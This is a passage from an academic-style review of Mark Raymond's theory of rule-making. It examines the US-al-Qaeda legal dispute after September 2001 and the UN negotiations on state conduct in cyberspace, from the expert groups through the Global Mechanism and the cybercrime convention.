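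Other governments knew how to assess this claim, and they largely accepted it. After a briefing the next day, the Council's president, Richard Ryan of Ireland, said that members had taken note of the American and British letters. International Information Programs also published his statement. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the Council and the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had both signalled that self-defence justified the campaign. This acceptance mattered because lawyers had long disputed whether an attack by a group rather than a state could trigger Article 51.

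Negroponte's letter also said that self-defence might require action against "other organizations and other States". Governments that had just accepted a war in Afghanistan didn't want the letter to justify another. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Annan told reporters that the line had "caused some anxiety among the membership" and that American officials had assured him they were only keeping their options open.

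Nobody could have expected al-Qaeda to accept any of this. It had no right of self-defence to invoke under the Charter and no seat from which to reply. Al-Zawahiri argued that Muslims must refuse to submit to international law, and al-Qaeda took Muslim governments' acceptance of it as evidence that they had abandoned Islam.

### How far the United States stretched the rules

The Bush administration also wanted to change the law it relied on in its arguments. In the February 2002 memorandum *Humane Treatment of Taliban and al Qaeda Detainees*, President Bush reasoned that only states could be parties to the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, and that a "new paradigm" of war against terrorist groups required new legal thinking. He concluded that none of the Geneva rules applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's summary, *White Memo from President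 Bush to the Vice President and Others* (2002), the excluded rules included Common Article 3, which sets minimum standards for conflicts that are not between states. Bush still ordered that detainees be treated humanely as a matter of policy.

Raymond counts some American responses to the attacks as proposals to change international rules. Critics saw lawbreaking instead, and *Executive Plans and Authorizations to Violate International Law* describes a common plan within the administration to violate the law on detainees. The 2004 Los Angeles Times opinion article *With ‘All Necessary and Appropriate Force’* rejects the charge of evasion and points to the order on humane treatment. The White House had announced its main decisions on detainees publicly, so other governments could respond to them. But it kept the order secret, as Fox News' *Bush Claimed Right to Waive Torture Laws* notes, and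 a secret reading of a treaty can't be a proposal to the other parties. In 2006 the US Supreme Court held that Common Article 3 did apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

Iraq offers a better comparison with the letter of October 2001, because the United States again took its case to the Security Council. In September 2002 the administration argued publicly for a broader right to strike before a threat became imminent. Few governments agreed. The United States failed to win a new resolution authorising force, and when it invaded the following March, it told the Council that older resolutions against Iraq already gave it authority. It evidently thought this argument would persuade more governments than its new doctrine of pre-emption. Most members still disagreed, but neither their objections nor the Council's procedures stopped the invasion. The comparison suggests that a well-founded claim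 attracts more support, although governments also had much more sympathy for the United States after September 2001 than they had for a war of choice.

### The Tower of Babel

Raymond's central finding is that each side relied almost exclusively on its own secondary rules, which made meaningful engagement extremely difficult. He calls this a "Tower of Babel" effect. Both sides spoke consistently about which rules they wanted and why, and both criticised the other's procedure. Yet neither could refute the other by citing its own authorities, such as Article 51 for American officials or Ibn Qudama for bin Laden.

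The two sides shared some ideas about content. In an interview excerpted in Macmillan's *Osama bin Laden Calls for Global Jihad*, bin Laden called self-defence "the right of all human beings", which is close to the Charter's description of it as inherent. If fit with existing ideas were enough, this overlap should have given them something to discuss. They did not build on it because they had no agreed way to decide who was the attacker or who could act for the victims. This is among this case's best evidence for treating procedure separately from content.

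Raymond also explains why neither side would compromise on procedure. In his chapter on the case, *Social Practices of Rule-Making and the Global War on Terror*, he argues that each side had absorbed its own ideas of legitimate rule-making and connected them with the purpose of a political community. Al-Qaeda drew on the doctrine of divine sovereignty, which makes adherence to God's law the basis of government. Accepting a Security Council ruling would have meant conceding that states may make law by agreement, which al-Qaeda was fighting partly to deny. American officials could hardly recognise a private group's right to declare war without undermining the system of states.

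Evers compares this case with the UN cyber talks, where governments agreed on the secondary rules. He concludes that practices of rule-making can occur without such agreement but need it to have an effect. This is slightly too strong, because Negroponte's letter did affect governments that accepted the Charter, even though rule-making between the United States and al-Qaeda failed.

Raymond's description of the rival procedures as "culturally prescribed" could mislead. Many modern Muslim jurists hold that international humanitarian law binds Muslim states because Islamic law requires Muslims to keep their agreements. The main division therefore separated al-Qaeda and other militants from nearly everyone else, including most Muslim governments and scholars.

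### The Taliban's mixed appeal

The Taliban, who governed most of Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden, appealed to both traditions. In September 2001 they called a council of clerics, which recommended persuading him to leave. The clerics also asked the United Nations and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference to investigate the attacks, and warned that jihad would become a duty if the United States invaded. Taliban officials asked Washington for evidence against bin Laden, as a government might when asked to extradite someone, and later offered to try him in an Islamic court. Bush had already said his demands were not negotiable.

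Pampinella infers from the Taliban's position that the two traditions can be combined. The jurists who treat treaties as binding agreements are stronger evidence for this, because they give a reason within Islamic law for accepting the other system's rules. The Taliban may only have been using arguments that might delay an attack.

The Taliban's failure is hard to interpret. Raymond could say that they performed the international part badly. The Security Council had demanded bin Laden's surrender in 1999, so a request for evidence two years later looked like evasion, and only three states had ever recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. But the Bush administration was unwilling to bargain, and a flawless request would probably have failed too.

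In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement at Doha. It called the Taliban the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, stated that the United States did not recognise the emirate as a state, and gave the date in both Islamic and Western calendars. The Security Council endorsed the agreement within two weeks. American negotiators and the Taliban, by then an insurgent movement, could evidently devise a workable procedure once both sides wanted American troops to leave. This supports Pampinella, but it also suggests that conflicting aims had been a bigger obstacle in 2001 than conflicting procedures.

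### Conflicting aims and separate audiences

The same problem affects the main case. Al-Qaeda wanted to drive the United States out of the Muslim world, and after September 2001 the United States wanted to destroy al-Qaeda. With those aims, they would probably have fought even if they had shared every secondary rule. Raymond concedes that the conflict was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The case therefore illustrates an argument without shared procedures, but it can't show how much their absence contributed to the failure. Showing that would require a case in which opponents with compatible aims failed to agree because neither accepted the other's way of making rules.

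It is also doubtful that the two sides were trying to reach agreement. Neither the 1998 fatwa, which called on Muslim scholars, leaders, young people and soldiers to act, nor Negroponte's letter to the Security Council was addressed to the other side. The 2002 letter was addressed to Americans. Its first request, after a long list of grievances, was that they adopt Islam, an invitation that classical jurists expected before an attack on unbelievers. But its author may have included the invitation to show Muslim readers that he had followed the rules.

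*Crushed in the Shadows* (Brahimi 2010) finds that al-Qaeda's leaders considered the battle for "hearts and minds" crucial, just as the Bush administration spoke of a war of ideas. Brahimi quotes a letter in which Atiyeh, a senior al-Qaeda figure, insisted that military action must serve policy and warned against alienating the people. The letter was written after the period Raymond covers, but it shows how much the group's leaders worried about Muslim opinion.

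Raymond accepts that appeals to sympathetic audiences mattered, but doubts that they explain everything, because technical arguments about who may make rules seldom move the public. He infers that the speakers had internalised the rules for rule-making. Some probably had, but neither side needed to move the general public with such arguments. Al-Qaeda wanted religiously serious recruits, who might ask whether a killing was lawful before taking part. Washington wanted bases, intelligence and troops from governments whose lawyers would read Article 51 closely. Speakers on both sides would therefore have had good reason to follow these rules even if they had no personal attachment to them.

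## United Nations rules for state conduct in cyberspace

In June 2013, a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small body whose members states appoint, agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology. Its experts came from fifteen governments, including Russia and the United States. A GGE of twenty experts extended the agreement in 2015. Between the two agreements, Russia sheltered Edward Snowden and annexed Crimea, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia. Raymond finds the agreements puzzling given these conflicts. He argues that the governments reached them because they accepted the same secondary rules, whereas al-Qaeda and the Bush administration did not.

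### From a Russian resolution to the 2013 report

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998, when it submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly (Tean, 2023). It wanted governments to consider outlawing the most dangerous "information weapons". The resolution the Assembly adopted that December did little more than invite governments to send in their views. American officials thought a treaty unnecessary. They also distrusted the Russian idea of information security, which governments could use to excuse censorship because it covered hostile content as well as hostile code.

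Russia made further proposals in 2011 with China, in 2015 with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and in 2023 with a few allies, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare. The United States resisted for some years, and in 2005 it cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution. The Obama administration handled the matter better. It co-sponsored the resolution in 2010, and its 2011 cyber strategy offered an alternative to the treaty by arguing that governments did not need to reinvent international law because the existing rules already applied online.

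The 2013 GGE wrote that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability". No earlier GGE had explicitly said so, according to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) volume. The experts also affirmed state sovereignty and the "norms and principles that flow from sovereignty", along with human rights and the law of state responsibility. They took note of the 2011 Russian and Chinese code of conduct. They added that states could develop further norms over time because the technology was unusual.

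In 2015 a later group of experts listed the UN Charter principles they considered most important, such as sovereign equality, non-intervention and the ban on force. They also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), but they did not mention that law by name.

| UN body | Years | Members | Result |
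|---|---|---|---|
| First GGE | 2004–05 | 15 | No agreed report |
| Second GGE | 2009–10 | 15 | Short report recommending more talks |
| Third GGE | 2012–13 | 15 | International law applies |
| Fourth GGE | 2014–15 | 20 | List of legal principles; eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth GGE | 2016–17 | 25 | No agreed report |
| Sixth GGE | 2019–21 | 25 | Humanitarian law named, for armed conflict only |
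| First OEWG | 2019–21 | All UN members | Earlier agreements reaffirmed |
| Second OEWG | 2021–25 | All UN members | Permanent successor agreed |

The OEWGs, or Open-Ended Working Groups, were forums on the same subject open to every UN member. All eight bodies worked by consensus.

### Applying old rules to a new case

Raymond treats the talks as a kind of rule-making that applies existing rules to new circumstances. He regards this process as both governed by rules and politically contested, according to *Theory seminar* (2017), a notice from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) of a talk he gave on the case.

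A government that wants a new treaty needs the consent of every state it hopes to bind. To apply an existing rule to a new case, it only has to show that the case falls under the rule, because the other states have already consented to it. They can dispute that interpretation, but they can hardly say that the UN Charter does not apply to cyberspace without seeming to claim the freedom to attack others or to grant that freedom to their enemies.

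Diplomats were familiar with this procedure long before 2013. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the Charter's rules on force apply regardless of the weapon a state uses. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia and China both belong, requires states to check new weapons against existing law. These precedents considerably strengthen Raymond's argument because they show that the procedure was accepted before anyone knew how the GGE would turn out.

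Raymond has more trouble explaining the timing of the agreements. He argues that they came when they did because a consensus was emerging among participants who still wanted different arrangements for cyberspace. Yet the GGEs of 2004, 2012 and 2016 had almost the same procedures, and only the 2012 group produced a report, so the procedures can't explain the difference. Governments may have changed their opinion about which procedure suited the problem, but if so, they changed it late. The Pentagon reported in 2011 that China had not accepted that the law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace, and Russian officials were criticising a NATO-backed manual on that law weeks before the 2013 agreement. Governments had been sending the UN their written views since 1999, so a historian could check whether their opinions on procedure changed before their opinions on substance.

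### Why internet governance was harder

Internet governance caused more controversy than the GGE reports did, although governments gave it a lower priority. Disagreement about procedure would explain this better than how much each issue matters to states, because the two fields differ in who may make rules at all.

In the General Assembly, every state has one vote, and companies and campaigners need permission to attend. Anyone can join the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It holds no formal votes, and the chair of each working group judges whether there is "rough consensus". At ICANN, the corporation that coordinates domain names, governments sit on an advisory committee whose advice the board may reject. People in the field use the term multistakeholder governance for this sharing of authority among governments, firms, engineers and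 civic groups. Raymond and the internet scholar Laura DeNardis called it an "inchoate global institution" in the title of a 2015 article.

In December 2012, six months before the GGE agreed, states met in Dubai to revise a treaty on telecommunications. Fifty-five of the 144 states entitled to sign refused, largely because they feared the text would give governments a way into running the internet. Many of the same governments were therefore reaching agreement in the GGE, where all of them accepted that states make the rules, while failing to agree in Dubai, where some did not. This is a better comparison than any in the al-Qaeda case, where the opponents were at war anyway. It is still imperfect, because the Dubai conference was also about money and control of content, and because GGE reports aren't binding, so governments risked less by agreeing to them.

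### A bargain, existing law or informality

The text of the 2013 report supports reading it as a trade in which Washington avoided a treaty and Moscow saw sovereignty recognised. Each side got the passages it wanted, and the line about further norms left open the possibility of the treaty Russia sought. But Washington's gain was itself procedural, since the discussion moved from making rules to applying them. If the parties had thought this shift made no difference, Russia would have given up nothing by accepting it, and the United States would have had no reason to offer anything in return. The bargain explains the report's terms, and Raymond's theory helps explain why the United States valued a procedural concession.

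James Lewis, a rapporteur for several of the GGEs, gives a simpler explanation in *Fragmentation or Like-Mindedness* (2024). He says that relations among powerful states ultimately determine security in cyberspace, and that states agreed on norms between 2009 and 2015 because they could still cooperate then. This explanation fits 2013 better than 2015, because Russia had taken Crimea by then. It also does not easily explain why another GGE reached consensus in 2021. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* calls that result "especially noteworthy" because of the tension at the time.

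In *Drawing the cyber baseline*, Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias (2022) argue that general international law covers every kind of state activity unless something limits it, and that such a limit cannot be presumed. They are responding to people who require evidence of state practice in cyberspace, and of states' belief that the law demands it, before accepting that a rule applies there. If they are right, international law already applied to cyberspace before the GGE agreed that it did.

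That would not make Raymond wrong, because governments that dislike a correct legal argument still have to be persuaded, and here that took fifteen years. Both sides of the lawyers' dispute are making claims about a secondary rule, the one that determines how much evidence is needed to extend an old rule to a new field. Governments disagree about this too. Britain accepts that international law applies in cyberspace but denies that sovereignty by itself forbids intrusions into foreign networks. Raymond is therefore right that "agreed-upon" secondary rules structured the general procedure of the talks, but he overstates how far governments agreed on the details.

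Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024), in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, observe that governments have avoided formal cooperation even as cyber operations have grown more sophisticated. They attribute this mainly to rivalry among several powers and the rise of non-state actors. Their argument explains at least as well as Raymond's why the 2013 agreement took the form of a non-binding expert report. It does not explain why the experts filled an informal document with formal law. Some states also prefer formal rules, and Russia has long campaigned for a treaty.

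### Deadlock, then two groups

The next GGE collapsed in June 2017. *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) reports that Russia, China, Cuba and several other states rejected references to self-defence and international humanitarian law. Cuba's expert said publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert replied that governments which refused to affirm these rules apparently believed they could act there without limits. This failure is hard for the theory to explain, because the group had the procedures of 2013 and 2015 and a more detailed record to build on. Shared procedure had helped governments agree that the law applied, but not how it applied once the answer might permit a military response.

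In 2018, Russia proposed that the General Assembly create an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), and the United States proposed a sixth Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Assembly approved the Russian proposal by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12, so many states evidently voted for both. Raymond's theory predicts that properly made proposals do better, but here two rival proposals succeeded within weeks of each other, and the UN ran parallel talks on the same subject for two years.

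Both groups agreed on reports in 2021. The GGE's experts finally named humanitarian law in theirs, but limited it to armed conflict and asked for further study of how it applied. The OEWG's report was less detailed, but the whole UN membership had consented to it, which Gronke and Steinbrecher say gave it particular weight. Both outcomes fit Raymond's argument. Governments that had refused to name humanitarian law in 2017 agreed to do so four years later, in the same kind of body and with careful qualifications, although relations between Russia and the West had not improved.

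### The working group of 2021 to 2025

Russia secured a second Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) by a vote at the end of 2020, before the first had finished. Western governments objected that this prejudged the first group's result, but they took part in the second. They and Russia agreed annual reports by consensus from July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These reports are hard to reconcile with the view that UN agreement depends on good relations between great powers.

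One possible explanation is that they contained little. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe states as divided throughout. European states, Japan, Australia and others said existing law was sufficient and wanted to discuss how it applied. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and others wanted new binding rules. Brazil and the Philippines were among those that thought the two approaches were compatible, since discussing existing law might reveal gaps for a treaty to fill. A second Lawfare article reports that Russia and a few allies also blocked the chair's checklist for putting the voluntary norms into practice. *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*, published in The Strategist, concludes that none of the main disputes "moved forward".

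Governments did agree on the next forum in July 2025. France, Egypt and others had proposed a permanent programme of action, and more than 150 states had voted for the idea in 2022, over Russia's opposition. Russia also wanted a permanent body, but one closer to the OEWG. Governments compromised on a single body called the Global Mechanism. Its full title, given in UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), includes the aim of "advancing responsible State behaviour" with information technology. It works by consensus, and governments set March 2026 as the deadline for its organisational session.

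The Global Mechanism has two thematic groups, one on the OEWG's main subjects and one on helping states build their technical capacity. An earlier draft had included a group on international law. Some states, particularly African ones, had wanted a place to discuss the law. European states and the United States worried that the group would be used to propose a treaty, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), and the next draft omitted it.

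This small dispute is some of the best evidence for Raymond's argument in the cyber record. Western governments had spent years asking for deeper discussion of international law, but they gave up a forum for it because they expected the forum to help their opponents. They would not have done this if they thought procedure didn't matter.

### One treaty succeeds and another fails

Russia had more success with cybercrime. It sent the General Assembly a draft convention in 2017, and in December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open negotiations. The United States and the European Union voted against. Many developing states voted in favour. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* notes that some did so because their regions lacked international law on the subject. The main existing treaty came from the Council of Europe, and most of these developing states had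 played no part in writing it.

The opponents then also used procedure. In 2021 Brazil won an amendment requiring a two-thirds majority for any substantive decision the negotiators could not reach by consensus, which made it much harder for Russia to carry its own text. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran forced votes on deleting several human rights safeguards and lost them all. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December. More than sixty states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. Human rights groups still fear that governments will use it against dissidents. Russia accepted a clause that could bring disputes under the convention before the International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out.

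Russia has sought a treaty on information security since the 1990s, and Lawfare finds that it used much the same methods for that treaty and the cybercrime convention, circulating drafts for years in different forms. Only the convention has succeeded. Developing states wanted help against criminals more than they wanted rules on cyberwar. Raymond could point out that the procedures also differed, since the security treaty had to get through working groups where any member can block a decision, while the cybercrime proposal needed only a majority in the Assembly. But Russia was free to ask the Assembly to vote on the security treaty too, and presumably has not because it would lose. Procedure explains how Russia turned support for the convention into a negotiation, and why the result differed from Russia's first draft, but not why states supported it.

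### How secondary rules change

The move from small expert groups to open ones was a change in secondary rules, and Evers objects that the book has no theory of such changes. He wants to know how contests over secondary rules begin, how actors know how to conduct them, and why some succeed.

Raymond comes closest to answering the middle question in *Confronting the Ubiquity of Norms in Cyberspace and Cyber Governance* (2020), a short article published the year before Evers's review. He writes that terms of reference, membership and voting rules can all advance a state's interests and values, and he cites the OEWG and the cybercrime resolution as examples of Russian and Chinese skill with them. He expects both states to improve as they master procedures that Western democracies have dominated since 1945. He advises Washington to put legitimate processes ahead of quick results and to prefer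 flexible, non-binding arrangements, in which mistakes do less harm.

The history of the UN talks suggests that diplomats know how to contest a secondary rule because they can follow a more general one. An Assembly resolution determines a GGE's membership, and a majority of the Assembly can pass a different resolution. Russia therefore changed the narrow rule about who takes part by following the broader rule of majority voting, which nobody questioned. It also had a popular argument, that twenty-five governments were discussing rules for 193. Song and Pehamberger (2026) see Russia's move as part of its wider effort at "chipping away at exclusive groups' legitimacy" in the UN.

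It remains unclear why the change came in 2018. The Assembly could have opened the talks to all states at any time, and Russia had itself sponsored the expert groups and provided the chairman of the first two. The obvious trigger is the deadlock of 2017. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty also turned to the Assembly after years of deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller body that works by consensus. Two cases are too few to show that deadlock in a closed forum regularly leads governments to an open one, but if it does, Raymond would have the beginnings of the theory Evers wants.

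*Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex* (Raymond and Sherman, 2023) is the closest of Raymond's later articles to Evers's question. It examines what its subtitle calls the "double transformation of an international diplomatic practice". Raymond also gave a keynote in Geneva in December 2023 titled "Beyond Code: The Battle for Influence in AI's Global Rulebook".

Daniëlle Flonk and Maria Debre study the same development in a 2025 article summarised by the Hitotsubashi Institute for Advanced Study (2026). They argue that autocracies have adopted the language of multilateralism and use it to weaken established norms from within and to keep non-state actors out of global institutions. China's resistance to a larger role for non-state actors in the OEWG is consistent with that argument. Such research can answer Evers's first objection by showing how governments alter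 a practice while appearing to follow it, but it leaves his other objection, that Raymond draws only on the era of sovereign states. Every government in the cyber talks, autocratic or democratic, assumes that states make international law, so testing the theory under different secondary rules would require a case in which people did not assume this.
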